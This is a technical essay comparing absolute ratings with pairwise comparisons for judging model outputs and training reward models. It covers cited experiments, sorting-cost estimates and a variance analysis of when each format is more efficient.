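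*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats under the most closely matched conditions. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The same five experts judged each painting in both formats. Their rankings agreed more when based on comparisons, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement among rankings, from 0 to 1) of 0.80, against 0.70 for ratings. The comparisons took 45,900 judgments and the ratings 3,750, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments. It tended to be larger for more subjective aspects, such as artistic conception. That may also explain the video results, since graders there looked for definite faults, such as deformed bodies, and could check each video without seeing another.

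Agreement among graders matters mainly because it affects what a model learns from them. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with two reward models, one based on pairwise comparisons and the other on 5-point ratings. They adopted the ratings-based one because it produced images with better texture and fewer flaws, though they show this with sample images rather than measurements. The two reward models also learned from different sets of images, and the instructions for comparing put faithfulness to the prompt first, while the ratings covered only visual quality and realism. *AIR* likewise got its best results when an AI grader scored each answer separately, and recommends this over comparisons and elaborate guidelines. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia researchers added human comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings,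 to test both kinds of reward model on matched data. They eventually combined the two, and the result ranked first among more than 140 models on a standard reward model test.

### Training a reward model without pairs

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model's scores need only put outputs in the right order. If so, the model doesn't have to predict how often one output would beat another, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula comes from settings where the same competitors meet many times. On one public leaderboard, for example, 130 chatbots averaged about 26,000 comparisons each.

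An alternative to Bradley-Terry training is an ordinary classifier. If A beats B, Bradley-Terry training adjusts the difference between their scores. The classifier instead treats the result as two separate examples, A labelled "win" and B labelled "loss", and learns to predict the label from a single output. The log-odds it gives to "win" become the output's score. If it labels both outputs correctly, it also orders them correctly, so a classifier that mislabels 5% of winners and 5% of losers can misorder at most 10% of the pairs.

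The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs with outputs from six language models, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model served as the grader, with added errors that were more likely when two outputs had similar scores. The error rate ranged from 5% to 38%, and the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. For evaluation, each trained model picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the original reward model scored its choice.

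The classifier generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and its accuracy fell less as labeling errors increased. With about 30% of the labels wrong, it did better at every number of comparisons. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% were wrong. Sun and colleagues explain that the classifier learns an output's average chance of winning, which varies less than its chance against each opponent and is therefore easier to learn from noisy data. The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), adds two datasets with the same general result.

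However, these labels come from comparisons rather than ratings, so a good answer that lost to a better one is labeled a loss. The experiment shows that training can work without pairs, but it doesn't test whether a grader who sees one output at a time gives useful labels.

Lian and colleagues collected pass/fail labels and found that training on pairs built from them worked better than training a classifier on them directly. They built the pairs by treating every pass as better than every fail, even for different prompts, so 100 judgments with 60 passes and 40 fails would yield 2,400 pairs. Training on pairs, including pairs of passes treated as ties, gave 78.5% accuracy, while a plain pass/fail classifier got 76.0%. They suspect that the classifier pushes all scores towards two values and so loses the smaller differences. No grader had compared any videos, so a developer can collect only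 ratings and still train on pairs.

Whether to train on ratings directly or on the differences between them depends partly on the prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses ratings that contain an offset for each prompt, as when a grader marks every answer to a tax question one point lower. Training on the ratings directly can leave an error that more data doesn't reduce. Subtracting one rating from another for the same prompt removes the offset but also discards information. The paper proves that for linear models either method can do better, with direct training ahead when the offsets are small and the differences between outputs give the model little to learn from.

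### Thresholds and comparisons across prompts

A comparison picks a winner even when both answers are wrong. With ratings, a developer can require a score of at least 4 and have the model try again or decline to answer if no output reaches it. When raters in the 2018 translation experiment compared translations, they couldn't indicate that both were terrible, because "no preference" could also mean that both were excellent.

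Ratings can also put outputs from different prompts on one scale. In the painting study, experts compared only paintings of the same type. To create a common scale across types, Zhao and colleagues used paintings that the experts had rated similarly as fixed points. Two standard ways of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the 1-to-5 scale with these fixed points and 0.28 without them.

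Comparisons can also cross prompts. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, this improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. But their simulated grader already had a score for every answer. A person asked whether a poem is better than a tax explanation would need some common standard, just as they would to rate the two.

Sometimes ratings are the only practical choice. A user of a chatbot or translation service normally sees one output and, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out, won't judge a set of alternatives.

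### What the position assumes

Relying on ratings alone makes sense if the following assumptions hold:

- The noise in a rating is small enough that asking for comparisons instead would not be worth the extra work.
- Graders use the scale alike, or the developer can measure and correct their leniency.
- A 4 means the same thing on every prompt and throughout the project, at least where the developer uses scores across prompts or over time.
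- The outputs spread over several levels. For *Introspective X Training* (2026), an AI grader rated training documents, but scores bunched together in collections that people had already selected for quality. The developers switched to comparisons there, with seven per document.
- The remaining ties do little harm, or averaging over graders breaks them correctly.
- Graders apply the same idea of quality when they rate as when they compare, so that without noise both questions would give the same order.
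- All of this is true of AI graders as well as people.

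## Ratings first, comparisons second

The combined method has four steps:

1. The grader rates every output once.
2. The developer groups the outputs by score.
3. The grader compares outputs within each group until the group is in order.
4. The grader compares outputs on either side of each boundary between groups, to catch any that the ratings put in the wrong group.

Some developers leave out the last step. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which covers a contest for automatic graders, describes a team that ranked outputs by an AI grader's ratings and used comparisons only to break exact ties. The team ran each comparison in both orders and kept the verdict only if the same output won both times.

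Comparisons can often break such ties correctly. Landesberg looked at 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally although the reference scores favoured one of them. In a direct comparison, GPT-5 picked a winner for 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

### Sixty-four answers in eight groups

Suppose an error-free grader rates the 64 answers from the earlier example on an eight-level scale, and eight answers land on each level. Merge-insertion sort can order eight answers with at most 16 comparisons, so sorting all eight groups takes at most 128. With the 64 ratings, the total is at most 192 judgments and 320 answer readings, counting repeats.

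Merge sort alone takes up to 321 comparisons, which means reading 642 answers. Under the same assumptions about length and reading speed, the combined method takes a person about six and a half hours instead of 13, and an AI grader uses 166,400 tokens instead of 321,000.

The 64 ratings save comparisons by replacing the later stages of merge sort. Merge sort also begins by making eight sorted lists of eight, which takes up to 136 comparisons, but it then needs up to 185 more to merge those lists into one.

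Rating first also reduces waiting, because the groups don't depend on each other and graders can sort all eight at the same time. To finish sooner, a developer can have every pair within each group compared at once, which takes 224 comparisons. With the 64 ratings, that makes 288 judgments in two rounds, fewer than merge sort's 321, which can take 120 rounds.

For best-of-n selection, the grader only needs to compare answers in the top group. Rating all 64 answers takes 64 readings, and finding the best one in the top group takes seven comparisons, or 14 more readings. The total is 78, against 126 for a knockout tournament among all 64.

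Most rating scales have fewer than eight levels. With five, each group contains 12 or 13 answers, and sorting all the groups takes up to 166 comparisons. The total rises to 230 judgments and 396 answers read, still well below the totals for merge sort.

### Answers in the wrong group

Now suppose that one answer in ten, or about six of the 64, gets a score one level too high or too low. For example, the answer that truly ranks 20th belongs in the third group, with the answers ranked 17th to 24th, but the grader might put it in the fourth. Comparisons would then move it to the top of the fourth group, because it beats everything there. It would finish 24th, because nobody compares it with the answers in the third group.

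Six errors of this kind leave about 21 pairs in the wrong order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.98. A developer who needs only a rough order could ignore them, but they matter more in best-of-n selection. If the best answer gets a 7 instead of an 8, comparisons within the top group won't find it. The developer can fix this by also finding the best answer in the second group and comparing the two winners, which takes eight more comparisons.

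Checking the boundaries takes few comparisons because sorting has already moved any misplaced answers to the edges of their groups. The grader compares the lowest answer in each group with the highest answer in the group below. If the answer from the higher group wins, every answer in that group must be better than every answer in the lower one, because both groups are in order. Seven comparisons can therefore confirm the order of all 64 answers if the grader makes no errors.

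If the answer from the lower group wins, at least one of the two is in the wrong place. Comparing the winner with the next answer up usually shows which one should move. Up to three more comparisons find where the misplaced answer belongs, and one more repeats the boundary check. The seven initial checks, plus five comparisons for each of the six misplaced answers, come to about 37 comparisons.

Graders often crowd most outputs into a few levels. Suppose two levels hold 26 answers each and the other six hold two each. Sorting a group of 26 takes up to 91 comparisons, so sorting all the groups takes up to 188. Repairing a misplaced answer also takes more comparisons, about seven, because there are more positions to search. These repairs matter more, because an answer on the wrong side of the boundary between the two large groups is out of order with 12 or 13 others on average, instead of three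 or four.

| | Ratings | Comparisons within groups | Boundary checks and repairs | Total judgments | Outputs read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal groups, no errors or checks | 64 | 128 | 0 | 192 | 320 |
| Eight equal groups, six answers one level off | 64 | 128 | 37 | 229 | 394 |
| Two groups of 26 and six of two, six answers one level off | 64 | 188 | 49 | 301 | 538 |
| Merge sort | 0 | 321 | 0 | 321 | 642 |

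With two crowded levels, the combined method saves only 6% of the judgments and 16% of the reading. If nearly every answer got the same score, the ratings would be wasted, because the grader would still have to do almost the whole sort.

These estimates assume that no rating is off by more than one level and that every comparison is correct. A grader who gets 20% of comparisons wrong would raise a false alarm at one or two of the seven boundaries even if every answer were in the right group.

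### An experiment with squares and animals

*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (Marcus, Wu and colleagues, 2011) tested the combination on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers had to order 40 squares by size. The smallest was 20 pixels wide and each of the others was three pixels wider than the one before, so the correct order was known.

In the comparison tasks, workers put five squares in order at a time. It took 78 tasks to cover every pair. At least five workers judged each pair, the majority vote decided the winner, and the squares were ranked by number of wins. In the rating tasks, workers scored five squares per task on a seven-point scale, with ten randomly chosen squares on display to give them a sense of the range. That took eight tasks, and each square's score was the average of five ratings.

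The comparisons produced a perfect order, with a tau of 1.0. The ratings reached 0.78, and collecting ten ratings per square instead of five made little difference.

The combined method started from the order given by the ratings. Each further task showed workers five squares from the current list and rearranged them according to the workers' answers. Marcus and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the five:

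- **Random choice** worked less and less well as the list improved, because most of the squares it picked were already in the right order.
- **Choice by confidence** picked five neighbouring squares whose ratings overlapped the most. This fixed local mistakes but didn't reliably move squares that were far from their proper place.
- **A sliding window** took five neighbouring squares, then moved a fixed number of positions down the list, returning to the top after reaching the end.

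The sliding window did best, but only with the right step size. With a step of five, it covered positions 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on up to 36 to 40, then repeated the same eight blocks, because 40 is a multiple of five. The order stopped improving after the eighth task because a square in the wrong block could reach the edge of that block but never leave it, like the misrated answer that got stuck at the top of the fourth group.

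With a step of six, the second pass started at position 3 and the third at position 5, so each pass straddled the boundaries of the one before. Squares far from their correct position could move a little closer on every pass. Tau rose above 0.95 within 30 tasks and reached 1.0 in about half the tasks that the full set of comparisons required.

These task counts don't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons, because each comparison task showed five squares. Putting five squares in order also orders the ten pairs among them, so 78 tasks could cover all 780 pairs. A grader who sees two outputs at a time needs up to seven comparisons to sort five, so 30 window tasks would become up to 210 comparisons. Merge sort could order all 40 squares from scratch in at most 177 comparisons.

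The experiment is therefore good evidence that the combination beats comparing every pair, but not that it beats an efficient sorting method. Marcus and colleagues avoided such methods because their workers' preferences were sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), which made Quicksort's results unpredictable.

Marcus and colleagues repeated the test with 27 pictures, mostly of animals, which workers ordered by adult size. There was no objective order, so the team measured tau against the order from the full set of comparisons. The sliding window raised tau from 0.76 to 0.90 within 20 tasks, which shows that the combined method approached the result of comparing everything, but not whether that result was right.

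### A pilot test for choosing a method

Marcus and colleagues used the same pictures to test when ratings are good enough. Workers also ordered them by how dangerous the animals were and by how much each animal belonged on Saturn, a deliberately nonsensical question. For each question, the researchers calculated kappa, which measures how well workers agreed with one another when comparing, and tau, which measures how well the order from ratings matched the order from comparisons.

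Both fell as the questions became vaguer. For size and danger, the ratings agreed reasonably well with the comparisons and cost much less. For Saturn, tau dropped sharply. Workers still agreed more than they would have by answering at random, but a picture of a rock came near the top in one run, in the middle in another and last in a third.

A random sample of ten items gave good estimates of both kappa and tau, so a developer could run a cheap pilot in which graders rate ten outputs and compare all 45 pairs. If kappa is very low, graders don't share an order, and there is little point in paying for a longer sort. If kappa is adequate, ratings are enough when tau is high, but the developer should use comparisons when tau is low.

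A high tau in the pilot also means ratings would give the combined method a good initial order. But ten outputs won't show how many of several hundred will get the same rating, so the developer has to check that separately.

### How the cost depends on the errors

Some sorting methods can correct wrong groups without a separate boundary check. *Sorting with Predictions* (Bai and Coester, 2023) assumes that every item has a predicted position, which may be wrong, and that several items may share one. Ratings fit this description because answers with the same score can share a predicted position.

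The method takes the items in their predicted order and inserts them one by one into a sorted list. The search for each item's place starts from the item inserted just before it and moves outwards, so a short move takes few comparisons, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the distance. An item can leave its rating group, so a misrated item just moves further.

Write d for the number of places between an item's predicted position and its true one. The number of comparisons is at most a constant multiple of

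Σ log2(d + 2)

where the sum runs over all items. Adding 2 makes each term at least 1, because even a perfectly predicted item takes some work to insert. With perfect predictions the sum equals n. With useless ones it grows like n log n, as in ordinary sorting. Bai and Coester also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

For the 64 answers, the sum has these values:

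| Predictions | Sum |
|---|---|
| Every position correct | 64 |
| Eight equal groups, no errors | 123 |
| Eight equal groups, six answers one level off | about 131 |
| Random positions | about 266 |

The sums show how the number of comparisons changes, but they are not the counts themselves because the bound leaves out a constant. Misrating six answers by one level adds only about 7% to the sum. Large errors also add fairly little if they are rare. An answer 60 places from its predicted position contributes about 6 to the sum, while a perfectly predicted answer contributes 1.

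A second version of the method uses fast but unreliable comparisons instead of predicted positions. An AI grader could make the fast comparisons and a person the slow, accurate ones. The grader suggests a place for each new answer. The person then checks that place against answers already in the list and, if it is wrong, backtracks only as far as necessary before searching again.

The number of human comparisons follows the same formula, except that d now counts the AI grader's wrong verdicts about that answer. For a long list, the person does only slightly more work than in an ordinary Quicksort, even if every AI verdict is wrong.

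This version has to insert the answers in random order. *Learning-Augmented Priority Queues* (2024) gives a method with the same guarantee for items that arrive one at a time in any order. That method would suit a developer who wants to rank answers while the model is still writing more.

All of these guarantees assume that the slow comparisons are never wrong. *Resorting Media Ratings* describes a program that allows for mistakes when re-ranking books or films a user has already rated. The program first turns the ratings into artificial comparisons by recording a win, a loss or a tie between each item and the next on the user's list. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to these results, then asks the user to compare adjacent items in the estimated order, concentrating on those with the most uncertain positions. Some of its choices are random, to keep it from repeating the same few questions.

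This program treats a rating as evidence that later answers can outweigh, so the groups have no fixed boundaries. Its weakness is that an artificial comparison counts as much as a real one, even if the original ratings were careless. The program also cannot reliably tell the user when the order is accurate enough to stop.

### Taking the first order from a model

When people make the comparisons, a model can supply the initial order. *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. To sort photographs of faces by age, CLIP first classifies each face as more like a child or an adult, then makes finer distinctions within each category. The program merges the results into three to five groups, gives every image a starting score, and runs merge sort. People compare only the pairs whose order the scores leave uncertain, and the program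 orders the rest.

The table shows how many comparisons people had to make. The minimum is log2(n!), rounded up.

| Faces | Every pair | Sorting alone | EZ-Sort | Minimum without a first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 126 | 89 | 108 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 240 | 142 | 215 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 582 | 467 | 525 |

EZ-Sort needed 20% to 41% fewer human comparisons than sorting alone. It stayed below the minimum at all three sizes, which is possible only because CLIP contributed information, some of it perhaps wrong. Park and colleagues also report that people decided 31% of the comparisons for 100 faces, which is hard to reconcile with the 467 in the table. Merge sort makes at most 573 comparisons at that size, and 31% of 573 is about 180.

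Three experts also used the program to order 30 images from each of three collections. For photographs of the retina, their orders agreed with a tau of 0.76, against 0.56 for sorting alone and 0.46 for ratings. Some of that agreement probably comes from the decisions the program made for the experts, which their orders shared. Checking whether the order is correct is a better test, and for faces, where the true ages are known, the order had a correlation of 0.90 with age.

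### Checking the model before trusting it

A poor first order can do harm if the program relies on it to skip comparisons. *Surprise-Guided MergeSort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026), a later system by the same researchers, addresses this. A model that reads text and images rates every item, and the program then checks the model against 100 human comparisons of random pairs. If they agree on fewer than 70%, the program abandons merge sort and repeatedly compares items with similar current scores instead. The ratings don't have to be very good to pass, since 70% agreement corresponds to a tau of only 0.4.

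If the model passes, merge sort starts from the model's order. The program estimates how uncertain each comparison is from three signals: how close the model's verdict is when it is given the pair in both orders, how close the two items' current scores are, and how much the model's repeated answers differ. The program sends the most uncertain pairs to people and settles many of the others itself, though less readily in later merges, where a mistake can move an item further.

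The test used three collections of images, ordered by quality, and three of sentence pairs, ordered by similarity of meaning. Each method had a budget of 600 human comparisons. A full sort of 200 images needs 1,246 comparisons in the worst case, more than twice the budget, so no method could finish one using human answers alone.

Surprise-Guided MergeSort reached an average tau of 0.711, compared with 0.681 for the best competing method and 0.668 for random pairs. The system beat random pairs by only 0.003 on one image collection, and random pairs did slightly better on one text collection. The model failed the check on a third collection, which contained artificially distorted images, so the program switched methods as intended.

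One version of merge sort skipped the comparison when the model's ratings of two items were far apart, on the assumption that such pairs were easy. It came last on all six collections, with an average tau of 0.374. A large gap in ratings is therefore not enough to justify skipping a comparison when the ratings are noisy.

The system's own lead is less certain. Each result comes from a single run, and Park and colleagues simulated the human answers by adding random errors to known scores. On the distorted images, the paper reports both 0.593 and 0.648 for the same competing method with the same budget, so chance may account for differences larger than the system's average lead over its best competitor. Park and colleagues also didn't measure how often the program was right when it settled a comparison itself, although the saving depends on those comparisons.

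### Comparing everything with one reference

Developers who want to avoid comparing every pair often compare each output with the same reference output. This works like a rating, even though it looks like a pairwise comparison. Each output gets one judgment, which doesn't depend on the other outputs being ordered. If the grader can answer "much worse", "slightly worse", "equal", "slightly better" or "much better", the result is a score on a five-level scale, and outputs with the same verdict remain tied.

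The choice of reference determines how useful the scale is. Suppose the grader only marks each of the 64 answers as better or worse than the reference. A reference in the middle splits the answers into two groups of 32 and orders 1,024 of the 2,016 pairs, or 51%. A reference that beats 56 of the answers orders only 448 pairs, or 22%. If the reference beats all 64, the comparisons don't order any pairs.

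In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect when ranking 22 language models on 750 prompts. They had five AI graders compare every pair of models on every prompt, which made about 866,000 comparisons. They then used each model in turn as the reference and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

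With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts were almost useless for ranking the others. Very weak references had the opposite problem because they lost too often.

Even good references left many ties. On average, two models got different verdicts on 61% of prompts with the most informative reference and 45% with o3 as the reference. The other prompts did not help separate the models. To reliably detect that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which the verdicts differ, a developer would need between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, more than the benchmark contains.

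These results are about ranking models, with each model's score averaged over hundreds of prompts. Ordering several outputs for one prompt is harder, because each output gets only one verdict unless the developer repeats the comparison. The method also assumes that if A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A is better than B. AI graders sometimes violate this assumption in individual cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect such violations to matter less when averaged over a whole benchmark, but that averaging isn't available for a single prompt.

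They recommend comparing all pairs when there are only three models, since that takes three comparisons per prompt, the same as comparing each with an outside reference. To see how a newly trained model compares with existing ones, developers should use the new model as the reference and draw no conclusions about the other pairs. For a full ranking of a larger set, they advise choosing a middling reference and testing it on a few prompts first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references. The reference also has to change as the models improve, because one that starts in the middle will eventually lose to nearly all of them.

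In the combined method, comparisons with a reference can replace the initial ratings. The reference then acts like the pivot in Quicksort. The grader has to read 128 answers instead of 64, counting the reference each time, but has a concrete standard to judge against. The comparisons within groups and the boundary checks stay the same.

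## How much noise a rating can carry before a comparison is worth more

Supporters of comparisons and of ratings disagree about whether ratings are too noisy to use. Researchers can test this by having people judge the same items in both formats and counting the mistakes.

### Seven tasks in two formats

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) compared scoring with pairwise comparison in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to score the items or compare them. Workers who scored entered a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Those who compared saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number, such as the older person.

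The team then turned each worker's scores into comparisons. If a worker guessed 40 for one photograph and 35 for the next, that counted as judging the first person older. A tie counted as half an error. Each comparison used only one worker's scores, so a worker's tendency to guess too high for everyone did not add errors.

The table shows the errors from 2014, the revised errors from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the revised median time per worker. Each cell gives the figure for comparing first, then the figure for scoring.

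| Task | Items | Errors, 2014 | Errors, revised | Time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 8 | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
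| Quality of advertising taglines | 10 | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 20 | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, direct comparisons had fewer errors than ratings on all seven tasks, with by far the largest gap for city distances. The revision by Shah and colleagues cut that gap from 29 points to three and reversed the result for taglines, so comparisons had fewer errors on six of the seven tasks.

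Taglines and search results are the tasks most like grading model outputs, because they call for an opinion about quality. They have no correct answers, so "error" for these tasks means the share of workers' answers that disagreed with each other. Comparing produced slightly more disagreement than scoring for taglines and slightly less for search results. Comparing had its clearest advantages with circles and piano notes, where people judge something they can see or hear directly.

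If people compared two items by privately scoring each and subtracting, derived comparisons should be as accurate as direct ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way. Ties may explain part of the gap in accuracy, though. People often guess in round numbers, which can produce ties, and if a tenth of the derived comparisons were ties, they would add five percentage points of error.

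### How long one comparison takes

Workers finished the comparison version faster on every task, but this doesn't show that one comparison takes less time than one score, because Shah and colleagues report the number of items in each task, not the number of comparisons. Scoring ten photographs took 70 seconds, or 7 seconds each. Comparing them took 31 seconds, which is 6.2 seconds per comparison if each worker made five, and 3.4 seconds if each made nine.

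If workers saw each item in only one pair, a comparison took longer than a score on five of the seven tasks. But the spelling, distance and piano-note tasks probably used more pairs than that, because a later analysis required a chain of comparisons connecting all the items in each task. Connecting d items takes at least d − 1 comparisons, so if all workers saw the same pairs, each made at least 7 comparisons of paragraphs for spelling, 15 of distances and 9 of notes. In that case, one comparison took at most 55% to 69% as long as one score, depending on the task.

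That is plausible when producing a number takes real work, such as counting every misspelled word. It may not hold for long model outputs, where reading takes most of the time and a comparison requires reading two outputs.

### Five workers per method

Those error rates describe single answers, but a developer usually combines answers from several graders. For the three tasks with connected comparisons, the team picked five workers at random from each format. They estimated every item's true value by averaging the scores in one format and fitting Thurstone's model to the comparisons in the other. They repeated this 100 times and measured the results by squared error, after rescaling the values to run from −1 to 1, and by Kendall's tau.

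| | Spelling | Distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparing | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, scoring | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Tau, comparing | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Tau, scoring | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

Comparisons produced a better order than scores on all three tasks. They also took less time and cost the same, since every worker earned 20 cents. On spelling, the squared errors were practically equal. They differed by 0.008, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.12 for comparing and 0.21 for scoring.

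The result for distances is doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of the pairs were in the wrong order, which matches the 2014 error rate, not the revised 20%. Averaging five workers who each get 20% of pairs wrong should give a much better order. Later versions of the paper revise the error rate but keep the old tau, so whatever led to the revision may affect the tau too.

### What the theorem establishes

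A comparison shows only which output is better, while a score also shows how good an output is, so fewer errors per judgment don't necessarily make comparisons the better choice. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how fast the error shrinks in each format.

Write s for the variance of the noise in a rating and t for the variance of the noise in a comparison, so that t is σ² in Thurstone's formula. Suppose a developer spends n judgments on d outputs and divides them evenly among the outputs or among the pairs. The average squared error in an output's estimated quality is then:

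- s × d/n for ratings
- c × t × d/n for comparisons, where c depends on how widely the outputs range in quality relative to the noise

Doubling the number of judgments halves both errors, and doubling the number of outputs doubles them. Comparisons keep up with ratings on long lists, even though the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs, because every comparison also helps to place outputs that weren't in it. The better format therefore depends on s, t and the range of quality, not on the number of outputs or judgments.

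The range matters because a comparison between very unequal outputs has a predictable winner. If two outputs differ by twice the typical comparison noise (2√t), comparing them gives about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as comparing two equal outputs. At three times the noise, it gives about 2%. A rating is equally informative at any quality, so comparisons are at a disadvantage when a developer needs accurate scores. The disadvantage is much smaller when only the order matters, since the order of two very unequal outputs is rarely in doubt.

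The theorem's limits on c are too loose to help much in choosing a format for a particular job. In the 2014 version, c lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and every quality is between −B and B. For outputs of nearly equal quality, κ is about 1/4, so c is between about 0.0002 and 80. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when t is below s/80, and for ratings only when t is above 5,000s. If B equals σ, the upper limit on c rises to about 10,000. In the 2016 journal version, Shah and colleagues report simulations with that range of quality that put c between 0 and 9. They leave the exact boundary to future work.

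### The break-even point for twenty outputs

For 20 outputs of similar quality, 190 judgments are enough to compare every pair once or to rate each output an average of 9.5 times. The better format is the one that estimates the difference between two outputs, A and B, with the smaller variance.

With ratings, each output's average score has a variance of s/9.5. The difference between two averages has twice that variance, or about 0.21s.

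Suppose at first that graders comparing two outputs report how much better one is, with an error variance of t. The round robin compares A with B once and also provides 18 indirect estimates, each combining A's and B's results against the same third output. Each indirect estimate contains two errors, so it is worth half a direct comparison. With the direct comparison included, the total is worth ten direct comparisons, which gives a variance of 0.10t.

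Real graders only name the winner. For outputs of similar quality, this loses about a third of the information and multiplies the variance by π/2, or about 1.57. The round robin therefore estimates the difference with a variance of about 0.16t.

The two formats break even when 0.21s = 0.16t, or t = 1.34s using unrounded figures. For d outputs, the break-even ratio is t/s = 4d/(π(d − 1)), which is 1.29 for 64 outputs and approaches 1.27 as d grows. Repeating the whole round robin and collecting the same number of extra ratings does not change this ratio.

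If a grader compares two outputs by privately rating each one independently and subtracting one rating from the other, t is 2s. The round robin's variance is then about 0.31s, roughly 1.5 times that of ratings. All of the excess arises because graders report only a winner. If they also reported the size of the difference, the variance would fall to 0.20s, slightly below that of ratings.

In the journal version, Shah and colleagues infer from the Mechanical Turk errors that t is less than 2s, which follows because a derived comparison contains the noise of two ratings. But if t is between 1.34s and 2s, ratings still produce the better order for the same number of judgments, even though direct comparisons make fewer errors than derived ones, because each rating of A helps to place it against all 19 other outputs.

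### When seeing both outputs helps

Comparisons are more useful than ratings when seeing both outputs together cancels enough of the error. As Christiano pointed out, a grader who sees only one output has to guess at the standard, such as how much detail the prompt calls for. Two separate ratings may rest on different guesses, while a comparison applies the same guess to both outputs, which cancels most of that error.

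If r is the correlation between the errors made in judging two outputs side by side, then t = 2s(1 − r). Comparisons break even with ratings at r = 0.33, when about a third of the error variance is common to both outputs.

Being on the wrong side of the break-even point makes ordering errors moderately more common. Suppose A is better than B by half the typical error of a single rating. The 190 ratings then rank A above B about 86% of the time, compared with 81% for the round robin if t is 2s and 90% if t equals s.

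The revised error rates give a rough estimate of t for the five tasks with correct answers. For ages, 13% of direct comparisons were wrong, which Thurstone's model predicts when two items differ by 1.13 times the typical noise. The 17% error in derived comparisons corresponds to 0.95 times the noise in the difference between two scores. If all pairs were equally hard, t was therefore about 1.4s. The second column instead assumes that the gaps between items followed a normal distribution, so some pairs were much easier than others.

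| Task | t if all pairs were equally hard | t if the gaps varied |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 0.8s | 0.2s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.9s | 0.6s |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.3s | 1.2s |
| Ages from photographs | 1.4s | 1.1s |
| Distances between cities | 1.6s | 1.3s |

The circle and piano-note tasks clearly favour comparisons, but the other three are near the break-even point of 1.34s and could favour either method. These estimates are probably too favourable to comparisons, because ties inflate the errors in the comparisons derived from ratings.

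### Counting outputs read

A round robin of 20 outputs takes 190 judgments but requires reading 380 outputs. If reading takes most of the effort, the same effort yields 19 ratings per output instead of 9.5. The variance from ratings falls to 0.105s, and the break-even point drops to t = 0.67s. Comparisons are then better only if one comparison is less noisy than one rating, even though it involves judging two outputs. If a comparison is just the difference between two private ratings, ratings are better by a factor of three.

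The break-even point is 1.34s divided by the ratio of a comparison's cost to a rating's. In Landesberg's test with GPT-4.1-mini, each comparison used 1.6 times as many tokens as each rating.

| What the developer pays for | Cost of a comparison, in ratings | Break-even t | Correlation r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1 | 1.34s | 0.33 |
| Tokens, as in Landesberg's test | 1.6 | 0.84s | 0.58 |
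| Outputs read | 2 | 0.67s | 0.66 |

Quicker comparisons shift the result the other way. On the spelling task, a comparison took at most 69% as long as a score under the assumptions above, which would raise the break-even point for a similar list of 20 to at least 1.9s. Comparisons would then be worth more even if the workers gained almost nothing from seeing both paragraphs together.

### What the calculation leaves out

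The calculation assumes that scores are fine-grained and that all graders use the scale the same way. Rounding to a few levels adds error to ratings, and so do differences in leniency when different graders rate different outputs. Both reduce how much other noise a rating can carry before a comparison is worth more.

It also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance and compares all of them equally often. Other fixed choices of pairs can give much less precise estimates. If the developer arranges the 20 outputs in a random chain and uses the 190 comparisons to compare each of the 19 neighbouring pairs ten times, the variance of an estimated difference averages 1.10t, seven times as much as in a round robin, because errors add up along the chain. Comparing one output with each of the other 19, ten times each, gives an average of 0.30t.

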